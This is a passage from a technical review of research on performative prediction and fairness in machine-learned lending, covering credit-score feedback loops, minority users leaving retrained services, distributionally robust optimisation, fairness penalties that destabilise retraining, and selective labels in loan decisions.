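Valdrighi and colleagues reran the FICO simulation with score gains of 37.5, 75 and 150 points for repayment, a loss of 150 for default and a loss of 50 for refusal. The bank lost five times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan. It balanced its own loss against the refusal rate of the worse-off group, using a fairness weight between 0 and 1. For the three gains, any weight below about 0.09, 0.19 and 0.27 respectively was a poor choice, because some higher weight did at least as well on both measures after the scores had changed, and better on one. At weights of 0.09, 0.19 and 0.27, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 620, 580 and 550, while the cut-off for white applicants stayed the same. The case for fairness therefore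 grew stronger as the gain from repayment increased. But the comparison covers only refusals and the bank's losses, and a lower refusal rate does not guarantee a higher mean score.

Errors in these assumptions affect borrowers more than the bank. Creager and colleagues simulated equal opportunity over several rounds, replacing each group's repayment rates with rates pooled across both groups. The bank's expected profit changed little, but the groups' expected score changes shifted much more, especially when borrowers actually followed the pooled rates. A bank could therefore badly misjudge its effect on borrowers without noticing it in its profits. Selective labels add to the uncertainty, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* adapts the FICO lending model to include them.

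The objection therefore defeats any general claim that demographic parity harms Black borrowers, but Liu and colleagues' central argument doesn't depend on that claim. If default hurts borrowers more than refusal does, and some applicants are likely enough to default, then a rule that requires a high enough acceptance rate will lower the group's mean score. Whether a given criterion requires such a rate in a real market depends on effects that Liu and colleagues assumed in their experiment.

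### A fair model that stops being fair in use

In Liu and colleagues' model, a bank can satisfy a fairness criterion and still harm the group the criterion is meant to protect. A decision that helps a disadvantaged group can also cause a model to fail a fairness criterion. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, give a simulated example of this in which the outcome is whether a loan applicant becomes a homeowner, not whether she repays.

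The applicants belong to two equally large groups, such as men and women. High earners make up 80 per cent of group 0 and 60 per cent of group 1. Before the model is introduced, lenders approve 80 per cent of high earners and 30 per cent of low earners in both groups. Without a loan, 80 per cent of high earners and 30 per cent of low earners become homeowners. A loan multiplies the odds of becoming a homeowner by ten, which raises these figures to about 98 and 81 per cent.

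Mishler and Dalmasso train a model on 10,000 applicants, using only income. It predicts that high earners will become homeowners and that low earners will not. About 45 per cent of low earners (0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 81) become homeowners anyway, as do about 94 per cent of high earners. Each rate is the same in both groups, so the model satisfies predictive parity.

Lenders then start approving more of the group 1 applicants with a negative prediction, perhaps as affirmative action. Mishler and Dalmasso report increases in the approval rate of up to about 60 percentage points, although a starting rate of 30 per cent leaves room for 70. After an increase of 60 points, lenders approve 90 per cent of these applicants. Since 81 per cent of those approved and 30 per cent of those denied become homeowners, about 76 per cent become homeowners overall. Among group 0 applicants with the same prediction,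 the share is still 45 per cent, so predictive parity fails. The model's accuracy for group 1 falls from 78 to 66 per cent. Yet nobody is worse off, and many more people in group 1 own homes.

In the other example, the model uses a feature unrelated to income, loans or home ownership. At first it makes both kinds of error equally often in each group, so it also satisfies equal opportunity. Lenders then approve more group 1 applicants with a positive prediction, by up to about 0.32. More of them become homeowners, and both error rates fall for group 1 only. Equal opportunity held when repayment rates drifted in the first section because the lender still told repayers from defaulters equally well. It fails here because the loans change outcomes only for people with a positive prediction.

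Demographic parity of the predictions still holds in both examples, because it does not depend on outcomes and the applicants' features stay the same. In Liu and colleagues' model, the scores themselves change, so demographic parity can fail too.

Mishler and Dalmasso recommend defining fairness by counterfactual outcomes, or what would happen to each applicant under a fixed decision, such as no loan. Approving more loans does not change who would have become a homeowner without one, so a model that is fair in this sense remains fair when lenders change their decisions. However, Mishler and Dalmasso assume that applicants' features and their outcomes under each decision stay the same over time. If a default lowers a borrower's score and her chance of repaying the next loan, as Liu and colleagues assume, a model can stop being fair in this sense too. The criterion is also hard to check for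 repayment, because the relevant fixed decision is to grant the loan, and lenders observe repayment only for applicants they approve (the selective labels problem).

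## Retraining when poorly served groups leave

In Liu and colleagues' lending model, a group's credit scores change but its members all stay in the population. People whom a model serves badly may instead leave, so the next training set contains fewer of them. A model that minimises average loss tends to fit the majority best, because the majority contributes most to the average. The higher loss this causes for a minority group is called representation disparity. If it drives minority users away, the retrained model fits the majority even more closely, and the disparity can grow.

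Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues analysed this loop in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), two years before the performative prediction framework existed. They had in mind services such as speech recognition, where users notice the errors themselves and can stop using the product.

### How a small imbalance grows

Suppose that group k has λₖ(t) users in round t and that bₖ new users join it every round. Let Rₖ(θ) be the group's average loss under model θ. The retention function ν(R) gives the share of users who stay when their loss is R, and it falls as R rises. The group's size then follows

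λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) ν(Rₖ(θₜ)) + bₖ.

After each round, the service retrains on the new mix of users. If a constant fraction ν of a group's users stays each round and bₖ new users join, the group levels off at bₖ/(1 − ν) users.

Suppose that K groups are equally large and have the same loss R, and that this is a fixed point, so retraining leaves the mix unchanged. The fixed point may still be unstable, meaning that a small imbalance grows. For a strongly convex loss, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that it is unstable if

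ρ_max(∇L H⁻¹ ∇Lᵀ) > K(1 − ν(R))/(−ν′(R)).

Here ∇L lists the slopes of the groups' losses with respect to the parameters, H is the curvature of the average loss, and ρ_max is the largest eigenvalue. The left side measures how much the groups' losses change when the mix changes and the service refits its model. The right side is small when retention is high or changes sharply with loss.

In their example, every data point z is 1 in one group and −1 in the other. The model is a single number θ with loss (θ − z)². With an even split, the best fit is θ = 0 and both groups have a loss of 1. The slopes are 2 and −2 and the curvature is 2, so the left side is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. If ν(R) = e⁻ᴿ, the right side is 2(e − 1), or about 3.4, which is less than 4, so the even split is unstable.

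If one group is larger than its fixed-point size by a small fraction δ and the other is smaller by the same fraction, retraining moves θ by δ towards the larger group. That group's loss falls to about 1 − 2δ, which raises its retention by a factor of about 1 + 2δ. After new users join, its excess is 3δ/e, or about 1.10δ, so the imbalance grows by about 10 per cent a round. The smaller group never disappears, because new members keep joining, but eventually only about 2 per cent of its members stay for another round. The larger group's loss approaches zero and its numbers keep rising, so the smaller group's share tends to zero.

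A small imbalance between groups can grow even when users are more patient. With ν(R) = e⁻ᶜᴿ, each round multiplies the imbalance by (1 + 2c)e⁻ᶜ. At c = 0.1, about a tenth of users leave each round, but the imbalance still grows by 9 per cent because the users who stay carry it forward. At c = 2, 86 per cent leave each round and the even split is stable because equal numbers of newcomers keep restoring the balance. The even split becomes stable when c exceeds about 1.26.

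Under absolute loss, no retention function can make an even split between the groups stable. The best fit is the median, which jumps to the larger group's value as soon as one group is larger.

A classifier can fail in the same way after appearing fair for a long time. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size. One linear rule could classify both groups accurately, but the best rule for either group alone was only 50 per cent accurate on the other. Users left in proportion to the error rate, and 1,000 new users joined each group every round. Retrained logistic regression started with similarly high accuracy for both groups. Random fluctuations then made one group slightly smaller, and on most runs accuracy for that group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

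### Minimising the worst case

A service that knows its users' groups could minimise the highest group loss directly. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that it does not know them, and propose distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Instead of the average loss on the data P, the service minimises the highest average loss over all reweighted versions Q of the data within a given distance of P:

R_dro(θ; r) = sup E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from Q and χ²(Q‖P) ≤ r.

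A group with population share α is a reweighted version of the data, with all the weight on its own members. Hashimoto and colleagues show that a radius of r = (1/α − 1)² is enough to include any minority group of that size, so the group's loss cannot exceed R_dro, even though the service never identifies the group. A radius of 1/α − 1 would be enough, because the χ² divergence between such a group and the population is at most that large. For a 10 per cent minority, their formula gives 81 instead of 9. A radius of 81 protects every subset down to about 1.2 per cent of users, including subsets that do not correspond to any social group, and this makes the model more cautious than necessary.

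In practice, the service picks a cut-off η and minimises the average of max(ℓ − η, 0)², where ℓ is a person's loss. People with losses below η add nothing to this average, and those with losses far above η get extra weight.

A low enough worst-case loss also keeps a minority from shrinking below a chosen share. For example, suppose two groups gain equal numbers of new users and neither ever keeps more than 80 per cent of its users. Hashimoto and colleagues' result implies that a group starting above 20 per cent of the population stays above that share if at least half its users remain each round. A service could not easily check this in advance because it does not know the retention function. In the simulated classification task, DRO kept accuracy at about 80 per cent. When the minority made up 1 per cent of the data, its accuracy was still 75 per cent.

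### The autocomplete experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on people, using a system that suggests the next word as someone types. They used tweets that earlier researchers had sorted by estimated demographic group into African-American English and Standard American English. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets, with African-American English making up 10, 40, 50, 60 or 90 per cent. For each mix they trained one model on average loss and another with DRO, ten in all.

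The 1,000 responses came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with 50 responses for each combination of system and dialect. Each worker retyped ten tweets in one dialect on an on-screen keyboard with suggestions, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing.

Running the experiment over many real rounds would have been too expensive, so Hashimoto and colleagues simulated them. They used the survey answers to estimate satisfaction and retention at every possible mix, and put these estimates into their equation for group sizes. In the simulation, DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, while lowering the majority's figures only slightly. If retention stayed constant, a group would level off at 3.3 times its number of new users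 per round with retention of 0.7, and at 6.7 times with retention of 0.85.

The workers gave real satisfaction ratings, but they had no chance to leave, and they typed in a dialect that Hashimoto and colleagues had assigned to them. Their comments also suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so the training loss was an imperfect measure of what they wanted.

*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined actual departures from a commercial music service, using about 410 million interactions. It counted listeners as having left if they did nothing on the service for 30 days. Close to half of the listeners who mostly chose niche items left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular items. Niche listeners may differ in other ways that make them more likely to leave, so the figures do not establish that poor recommendations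 caused their departure.

In Shashidhar and colleagues' model of the service, niche users leave once the majority's share passes a threshold, but the threshold moves as people come and go. In one simulation with a majority share of 50 per cent, the threshold started at 53 per cent and both groups became more active. The threshold then fell to 49 per cent and the niche group left entirely, so early growth in both groups does not guarantee that both will stay.

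Competition can change the outcome, because people who leave one service may join another. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models users who move towards services that predict them better, while each service retrains on its current users. In the stable outcomes, each subpopulation uses a single service, and the results are better than with one service for everyone. Specialised lenders might serve neglected borrowers in a similar way, though they would not help a borrower whom every lender refuses.

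### Why loan applicants leave

A loan applicant probably cares more about approval than accuracy. If a bank correctly predicts that she would default and refuses her, its prediction error is low, but she may still not come back. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, use the same kind of equation for group sizes but let retention depend on whatever matters in a given setting, which for loans and jobs could be the approval rate.

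Suppose a decision-maker applies a fairness criterion afresh in every round, and whenever one group's share rises, the new decisions raise that group's retention and lower the other's. If both groups start small, with sizes proportional to the number of new members each gains, then a group whose share begins to fall keeps losing share. This can happen under demographic parity or equal opportunity if the criterion equalises something other than what makes people stay.

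In the lending example from the first section, equal opportunity still holds after the groups' repayment rates diverge, but the lender accepts 62 per cent of one group and only 50 per cent of the other. If only accepted applicants return and equal numbers of new applicants arrive from each group every round, the groups level off at 2.63 and 2 times the number of new applicants each gains per round, and the disadvantaged group ends up with 43 per cent of the pool. Demographic parity would keep the groups equal in size, but as Liu and colleagues showed, it can also lead a bank to make loans that harm the disadvantaged group.

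Zhang and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker should choose the criterion to match the reason people leave. This requires a reliable model of departures, which few lenders are likely to have.

### Stable models that serve one group

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) study the same problem within the performative framework in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*. They ask whether the stable models that retraining finds are fair when the population's current state depends on its past state as well as on the deployed model.

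In their first example, every data point in group a is 1 and every data point in group b is 0. Group a starts with a share p of 0.7. The loss is squared error, and group a's share rises by a tenth of the difference between group b's loss and its own. If the bank retrains on the current mix, the best fit is θ = p. Group a's loss is then (1 − p)² and group b's is p², which gives

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + 0.1(2pₜ − 1),

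up to a maximum of 1. Each round multiplies the distance from an even split by 1.2.

| Round | Share of group a | Loss for group a | Loss for group b | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.210 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.068 | 0.548 | 0.192 |
| 2 | 0.788 | 0.045 | 0.621 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.846 | 0.024 | 0.715 | 0.131 |
| 4 | 0.915 | 0.007 | 0.837 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.995 | 0.002 |
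| 6 | 1.000 | 0.000 | (nobody left) | 0.000 |

A bank that monitored only its average loss would see that loss fall every round. The final model is stable and has a performative risk of zero, so it is also a performative optimum. Searching for the optimum instead of retraining would not protect group b.

Jin and colleagues describe this model as the stable solution, but there are two others. If everyone belongs to group b, θ = 0 is stable. With an even split, θ = 1/2 is stable and both groups have the same loss, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts exactly there. The convergence theorem does not apply because the previous mix of groups carries over in full into the next round. The example shows that retraining can lead to an unfair stable model even when a fair one exists.

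In the second example, the groups' shares stay fixed at 0.7 and 0.3, but people can alter their features. Applicants' original features x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an applicant is qualified if her original x is at least 0.5. The bank accepts everyone whose altered feature is at least θ. Members of group a can raise their feature by 0.2θ and members of group b by 0.01θ, but doing so doesn't change whether they are qualified.

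After the change, qualified members of group a have features of at least 0.5 + 0.2θ. Because group a is the majority, the bank maximises accuracy by putting its cut-off at that minimum. If the cut-off starts at 0.5, retraining moves it to 0.6, 0.62 and 0.624, and it settles at 0.625, where θ = 0.5 + 0.2θ.

The bank now classifies everyone in group a correctly. In group b, qualified people have features of at least 0.506, but the bank refuses those below 0.625. These refusals are its only errors in group b. They affect 24 per cent of the group's qualified members and leave accuracy for the group at 0.88. They occur because the bank's threshold accounts for gaming by group a, and group b cannot afford to do the same. The bank accepts 50 per cent of group a and 38 per cent of group b, although the groups are equally qualified.

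### How fairness corrections can stop retraining from settling

One remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective for the gap between the groups' losses. Jin and colleagues warn that this can make the objective non-convex. Their example has two equally large groups, with x = 1 and y = −1 in group a, x = 2 and y = 1 in group b, and a loss of (y − θx)². The groups' losses are then (1 + θ)² and (1 − 2θ)², which both equal 1 at θ = 0 and 9 at θ = 2. The penalty is therefore zero at both points, but it rises and then falls between them. With a penalty weight of 0.6, the whole objective curves downwards at θ = 1.

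The guarantee that retraining settles requires convexity, but retraining can also settle without it. The objective in this example is not convex, but it has only one minimum, near θ = 0.07, and the data do not respond to the model, so the bank finds the same model every time it retrains.

A different example shows that the danger is real. Let the groups again be equally large, with x = 1 in group a and x = 2 in group b. Outcomes in group b are always 0. If the bank has deployed φ, outcomes in group a vary around −εφ with a variance of 3. When ε is tiny, the groups' losses are about θ² + 3 and 4θ². Without a penalty, each retraining replaces φ with −εφ/5, and the model settles at 0. Now add the squared gap divided by 4, which is the variance of the groups' losses. The objective becomes approximately

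(5θ² + 3)/2 + (3θ² − 3)²/4,

which is lowest at θ = 2/3 and θ = −2/3. After the bank deploys the positive model, outcomes in group a fall slightly, which makes the negative one the better fit. Once the bank deploys that, outcomes rise and the positive model fits better again. Retraining flips between them forever from any starting point, however small ε is.

Jin and colleagues also report a simulation in which retraining with the gap penalty did not converge. The task was to estimate a mean. In that task the gap between the groups' losses is linear in θ, which makes the penalty convex, so something other than lost convexity must explain the failure.

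Reweighting the data towards the worst-off group can also cause cycles. Jin and colleagues take two groups with data points at 1 and −1, and let the share of the group at 1 be (1 + θ)/2, where θ is the current model. If θ = 0.2, the shares are 60 and 40 per cent, and the group at −1 has the higher loss. The bank finds the mix with the highest loss within a χ² distance of 1/6, which is 40 and 60 per cent, and fits its next model to that mix, which gives θ = −0.2. The shares then reverse, the group at 1 has the higher loss, and the next model is 0.2 again.

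The cycle arises because the bank chooses the weights against its previous model. DRO, as Hashimoto and colleagues define it, chooses the model and the worst mix together. In this example it would give θ = 0, where both groups have the same loss and no reweighting can raise it. The population would then split evenly and stay that way. The example is therefore evidence against choosing weights from the previous model, but not against DRO. Jin and colleagues are right, however, that Hashimoto and colleagues did not prove convergence. Peet-Pare, Fyshe and Hegde, in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, built a worst-case objective into performative prediction, but Jin and colleagues consider the assumptions it needs for convergence too strict and too hard to verify.

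### Penalising high losses

Jin and colleagues' own methods penalise high losses instead of differences between losses. Let p_s be the share of group s, L_s(θ) its average loss, and L(θ) the average loss over everyone. The number ρ sets the strength of the correction. If the bank knows people's groups, it can minimise

L(θ) + ρ Σ p_s L_s(θ)².

If it does not, it can penalise each person's squared loss:

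L(θ) + ρ E[ℓ(z; θ)²].

A third method gives each group s a weight proportional to p_s(1 + ρL_s), where L_s is the group's loss under the previous model. Its squared-loss penalties are convex when the losses are convex and never negative, so they cannot create the hump that a gap penalty can. The method still relies on the previous model, but it changes the weights less abruptly than switching to the worst mix. In the example that cycled between 0.2 and −0.2, setting ρ = 1 moves θ from 0.2 to about 0.004 in one round.

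The guarantee covers losses that are γ-strongly convex and β-smooth and never exceed some maximum, ℓ_max. Sensitivity ε now limits the response to the previous population as well as to the model. Jin and colleagues state that there is one fair stable model, and that retraining converges to it, if

ε(1 + β̃/γ) < 1,

where β̃ is (1 + 2ρℓ_max)β for the penalties and (1 + ρℓ_max)β for the reweighting. A stronger correction therefore requires a population that responds less. With β = γ and a maximum loss of 1, ε must be below 1/2 without a correction, below 1/4 for a penalty with ρ = 1, and below 1/12 for one with ρ = 5.

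These limits look too high. The gradient of ℓ² is 2ℓ∇ℓ, and both ℓ and ∇ℓ change when the data change, but the published proof accounts only for the change in ∇ℓ. For squared error with a penalty on each person's squared loss, a direct calculation gives β̃ = (1 + 6ρℓ_max)β, which lowers the limits to 1/8 for ρ = 1 and 1/32 for ρ = 5.

Jin and colleagues also prove that raising ρ in the group penalty never widens the gap between the groups' losses at the stable model. The proof assumes that there are two groups, that only their shares change and not the data within each group, that the majority always has the lower loss, and that a wider gap in losses leads to a wider gap in shares. The result does not extend to applicants who game their features, as in the second example.

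The new methods also fail to keep group b from leaving in the first example, which the guarantee does not cover. With the group penalty, the best fit stays above 1/2 whenever group a is the majority, so group a has the lower loss and its share keeps rising. Even with ρ so large that only the squared losses count, group b is gone after 13 rounds instead of 6. The correction slows the departures but would stop them only if it made the two groups' losses equal.

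### Tests on synthetic and real data

In their experiments, Jin and colleagues make groups react less severely to being poorly served. A group's next share of the population is roughly the average of its current share and the fraction of the two groups' summed losses that comes from the other group. A minimum share keeps either group from disappearing.

The synthetic test uses 10,000 samples from two groups with shares of 0.3 and 0.7 and average target values of 0.3 and 0.7. It runs 30 rounds of retraining with each of seven random seeds. Ordinary retraining produced the widest gap in losses between the groups and the smallest minority. All three corrections reduced both problems, more so at ρ = 0.7 than at 0.3, and reweighting did best. However, the published formula gives reweighting little scope to produce this result, because the groups' target values are so close together that, at ρ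 = 0.7, it can raise the minority's weight relative to the majority's by at most about 11 per cent.

The credit test uses the Give Me Some Credit records from the simulated credit scorer, with applicants grouped by age. Applicants shift the features they can change, with ε = 0.1, and each group's share also responds to its loss. Jin and colleagues tried ρ = 1 and ρ = 5 and found that all three methods reduced unfairness, with the penalty on individual losses apparently the most effective. If they used the same curvature as Perdomo and colleagues, the guarantee would require ε below about 0.0265 even without a correction, so it would not explain this success at ε = 0.1. The records are real, but the departures and gaming are simulated using assumed rules.

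The last test trains a small neural network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one group and 5 to 9 as the other. The loss is not convex, so there is no guarantee. Over 50 rounds the corrections still made the results fairer, but at ρ = 0.3 the reweighting and the group penalty were unstable.

### Equal losses and unequal decisions

All of these methods aim at equal or at least bounded losses, but groups with equal losses can still get very different decisions. In the earlier example, where group a can raise its features by more than group b, a cut-off of θ = 0.559 makes accuracy 94.7 per cent in both groups once applicants have responded. The errors in group a are all unqualified people whom the bank accepts, while those in group b are all qualified people whom it refuses, about 11 per cent of the group's qualified applicants. Demographic parity fails because the bank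 accepts 55 per cent of group a and 45 per cent of group b, and equal opportunity fails because it refuses qualified people only in group b.

Hashimoto and colleagues themselves call DRO unsuitable for loan or admissions decisions. The people with the highest losses may not belong to any group that has suffered discrimination, and DRO cannot distinguish a badly served minority from noisy or manipulated records. In lending, many of the highest losses would come from borrowers who looked safe and then defaulted through bad luck.

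Equal losses do not protect people's later welfare either. If "qualified" means that an applicant would repay, the additional loans to group a in this example all end in default. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, each default would lower the borrower's credit score by 150 points. Valdrighi and colleagues studied the later harms of unfair lending over a single step and left the connection with stable models to future work.

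A bank would also struggle to measure the losses it is supposed to equalise. At the cut-off of 0.559, everyone it accepts from group b repays, while about 10 per cent of those it accepts from group a default. If the bank calculates losses only from the loans it made, its model looks perfect for group b, and a fairness correction would shift weight towards group a.

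## Retraining when only accepted applicants' outcomes are seen

A bank that retrains its model needs to know which applicants repay, but it finds this out only for the people it lends to. The theorem showing that repeated risk minimisation (RRM) converges assumes that the bank sees everyone's outcome, including whether refused applicants would have repaid. Selective labels make it much harder to find the applicants a model underrates than those it overrates. When the bank lends to an overrated applicant and she defaults, the default enters the next training set, but when it refuses an underrated applicant, it never learns that she would have repaid.

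*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2021) shows how an employer can keep underestimating a group of applicants because it never interviews them. In the paper's example, 20 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another would get the job if interviewed. An interview is worth its cost only if the chance of a hire is above 30 per cent, so the firm should interview only the second group. But the firm has interviewed just two people from the first group, one of whom it hired, and one from the second, whom it turned down. A model fitted to these records puts the chances at 50 per cent and zero, so the firm interviews only the first group. As it retrains on the results, its estimate for that group falls towards 20 per cent, and eventually it stops interviewing them too. Its estimate for the second group stays at zero because it collects no new data on them. That initial estimate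 of zero was not unlikely, since 60 per cent of the second group would be turned down after an interview.

Retraining now returns the same model every time, but the model is not performatively stable, because it is not the best fit to the whole population. A firm that tests for stability by refitting the model on its own records can therefore wrongly conclude that the model is stable.

The records of accepted applicants are still reliable within limits. If a bank decides using only the recorded features, refused applicants would repay at the same rate as accepted applicants with the same features. But under a strict cut-off, the bank accepts nobody who resembles the applicants well below the cut-off, so it has to guess their repayment rates from those of applicants who scored higher.

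### A wrong answer in a population that never moves

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, by Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, contains an example in which this guess is as wrong as it can be. Nine in ten applicants have a weak credit file (x = −1) and one in ten has a strong one (x = 1). All of them would repay, whatever the bank does. The bank predicts a repayment chance of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ lies between 0 and some maximum B, and lends if θx is at least zero. A larger θ raises the prediction for strong files and lowers it for weak ones. The average logistic loss over all applicants is

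0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)),

which rises with θ. The best fit is therefore θ = 0, which gives everyone a prediction of 1/2 and a loan.

Suppose the bank starts at any θ above zero. It lends only to people with strong files, who all repay. On their records the loss is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so the first retraining moves θ to B and later ones leave it there. The bank ends up at the opposite end of the permitted range from the right answer. If B is 5, the loss on accepted applicants is 0.007, which looks almost perfect. The loss over all applicants is 4.51, compared with 0.69 at θ = 0, and the bank turns away nine in ten good customers.

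The population's sensitivity is zero here, so ordinary RRM with every outcome visible would reach θ = 0 in one round. But the accepted data include everyone at θ = 0 and only strong files at any higher θ, so even a tiny increase from 0 shifts their distribution by 1.8 in earth mover's distance. Selective labels can therefore make a fixed population look like one that reacts strongly to the model.

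The example depends partly on a very limited model. Without a constant term, the model cannot give both kinds of applicant a high chance of repaying. Adding a constant c would allow this, but the bank can estimate only c + θ from the records of strong-file borrowers, and its prediction for weak files depends on c − θ. That prediction would then depend on something arbitrary, such as the penalty used in training.

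### Retraining for the worst case

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo propose a method that they call robust RRM. It uses the features of refused applicants, which the bank does see, together with limits on how likely they are to repay. Let α(x) be the true chance of repayment for someone with features x, and suppose that the bank knows it lies between l(x) and u(x). Let Δ be the model's loss if the person repays minus its loss if she defaults. The expected loss is

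(loss if she defaults) + α(x)Δ.

This is a straight line in α(x), so its highest possible value is at l(x) or u(x). To avoid a sharp switch between the two, the method uses the smooth upper bound

(loss if she defaults) + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)).

In each round, the bank adds the actual losses on accepted applicants to these worst-case losses on refused ones and picks the model with the lowest total. The smooth version keeps the strong convexity of the original loss. If the bank knows α(x) exactly, so l = u, the bound exceeds the expected loss by the constant log 2, which does not affect the choice of model.

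If the bank knows nothing, l is 0 and u is 1. For logistic loss, the method then treats each refused applicant as though her chance of repaying were one minus the model's prediction. If the model predicts a 10 per cent chance, the loss is calculated as though her chance were 90 per cent. This pulls predictions for refused applicants towards 1/2, where neither outcome would produce a very large loss.

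In the example above, robust RRM with no knowledge settles at θ = log(10/9), or about 0.105, instead of B. This is close to the right parameter value, but the bank still refuses everyone with a weak file because −0.105 is below the cut-off. If the bank knew that at least 12 per cent of weak-file applicants would repay, the method would give θ = 0, and the bank would lend to everyone and see all the outcomes.

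The guarantee builds on the convergence theorem for ordinary RRM. With full labels, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most η = εβ/γ. Let κ be the largest gap that can arise in one round between the robust model and the one the bank would have fitted with full labels. Then each robust round satisfies

new distance ≤ η × (old distance) + κ,

and if η is below 1, the distance eventually falls to κ/(1 − η) or comes as close to that as one likes. For logistic regression on features of length at most R, κ is at most R/γ times the average width of the interval between l and u, counting accepted applicants as zero. Refusing fewer people and knowing more about them both tighten the limit.

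This does not prove that robust RRM settles. The worst-case loss can change abruptly with the data, so the model might keep moving within the permitted distance. The limit on that distance can also be far too loose to be useful. In the example with B = 5, it is about 135, although the whole range of θ is only 5 and the actual distance is 0.105.

The bank can calculate l and u from the outcomes of people it accepted in earlier rounds. Suppose the chance of repayment changes by at most L per unit of distance between two people's features. If L is 0.15 and a refused applicant is two units away from accepted applicants who repay 60 per cent of the time, the refused applicant's chance of repaying is between 30 and 90 per cent. The intervals narrow as successive models accept different kinds of people. If the model also affects repayment directly, the bank needs a second constant that bounds the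 size of that effect.

### A test on credit scores

The paper tests the method on a simulated population built from FICO data, adapting the lending model of Liu and colleagues. Each of the 400 rounds has 100,000 applicants, of whom 12 per cent are Black and 88 per cent white. The bank fits a logistic regression to credit score and race, and lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 50 per cent. Scores start on a scale from 0 to 100, and in response to the model each one shifts by

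ε × (α(x) − 0.5) × (predicted chance of repaying).

Here ε sets the size of the shift and is not the sensitivity bound in the theorem. In the main test ε is 50, so the score of a person whose true and predicted chances are both 90 per cent rises by 18 points, and the score of someone whose chances are both 20 per cent falls by 3. Refused applicants' scores also move, unlike in Liu and colleagues' model, because the shift depends on the prediction rather than the decision. This suits the theory, which requires a population that does not jump when someone crosses the cut-off, but it is less like real lending.

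The bank's objective includes a demographic parity penalty, equal to 0.3 times the squared difference between the two groups' average model scores. The penalty uses only predictions, so missing outcomes do not affect it.

Averaged over ten runs, the final performative risk of robust RRM was 0.336, about half that of predicting a 50 per cent chance for everyone. Its distance was 0.212 from the stable model that Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo found by running ordinary RRM with every outcome visible. Robust RRM came close to matching that model's loss and its gap in predicted acceptance between groups.

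None of the other methods in the main test got as close to the stable model:

- Training only on accepted applicants left the model further away.
- Averaging accepted data from the last three rounds, as Khorsandi and colleagues suggest for faster convergence, gave almost identical results. Old data do not help if they omit the same people.
- An expectation-maximisation method, which fills in missing outcomes with the current model's predictions and then refits, also ended further away. When the researchers raised ε to 90 and 150, however, it matched the performance of RRM with full labels.
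- A doubly robust estimator, which combines predicted outcomes with weights for each person's chance of acceptance, diverged. It requires everyone to have some chance of acceptance, and a strict cut-off gives many people none.

In this simulation, refused applicants really were poor risks. By the end, the method bounded their average chance of repaying between about 16 and 24 per cent. The test therefore provides little evidence about a bank that refuses many people who would have repaid, as in the two-point example.

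The main weakness of the method is that the bank cannot learn L from accepted applicants alone, because populations that behave identically above the cut-off can still differ greatly below it. In the main test, the researchers gave the bank the correct value, 0.15. They also tried wrong values, and a value the bank could estimate by accepting 2,000 applicants at random.

| Value of L used | Distance from stable model | Performative risk |
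|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.159 | 0.336 |
| 0.1125 | 0.187 | 0.336 |
| 0.15 (correct) | 0.212 | 0.336 |
| 0.1875 | 0.241 | 0.336 |
| 0.225 | 0.282 | 0.336 |
| 0.287 (estimated from random acceptances) | 0.363 | 0.337 |

Values that are too low do better here because they give narrower intervals that still contain the truth for most people, but they lose the guarantee. The distance from the stable model more than doubles from the top of the table to the bottom while the risk hardly changes, so that distance is a poor guide to how much the missing outcomes harm the bank.

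The estimate of 0.287 is an upper confidence limit, so it is deliberately cautious. The estimate was 0.457 with 200 random acceptances and 0.207 with 10,000. It is also based on the assumption that repayment follows a logistic curve, which is not quite true of the simulated population.

In credit scoring, reject inference means guessing the outcomes of refused applicants. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) tests it on real loans from a randomised trial, so the researchers could check models against the full range of borrowers. They conclude that reject inference is difficult and improves scoring only modestly. Correcting for the missing applicants when evaluating a model helped more. Using such a correction to decide how many people to accept raised profit by about 8 per cent.

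### Fairness checks that miss the refused

Missing outcomes also distort measures of fairness. Equal opportunity compares acceptance rates across groups among people who would repay. If a bank calculates these rates from accepted applicants only, every group's rate is 100 per cent and the gap is zero, even if the bank refuses nearly all the good borrowers in one group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* makes this point.

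Using predictions to fill in the missing outcomes of refused applicants can mislead. Suppose a bank refuses 80 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another, and its predicted repayment rate for refused people is 10 percentage points too low in both. It then underestimates the share of all applicants who would repay, by 8 points in the first group and 4 points in the second. The equal prediction errors create a false difference of 4 points between the groups.

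One remedy is SELLF, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns a lending policy by trial and reward. It penalises both the estimated fairness gap and policies under which the accepted and refused populations look too different. The second penalty pushes the bank to give more kinds of applicant some chance of a loan. In a simulated FICO market, where a score rises by one step after repayment and falls by one after default, SELLF's true equal-opportunity gap averaged 0.03. Four ordinary algorithms, three of them designed to limit unfairness, had gaps of 0.30 to 0.41.

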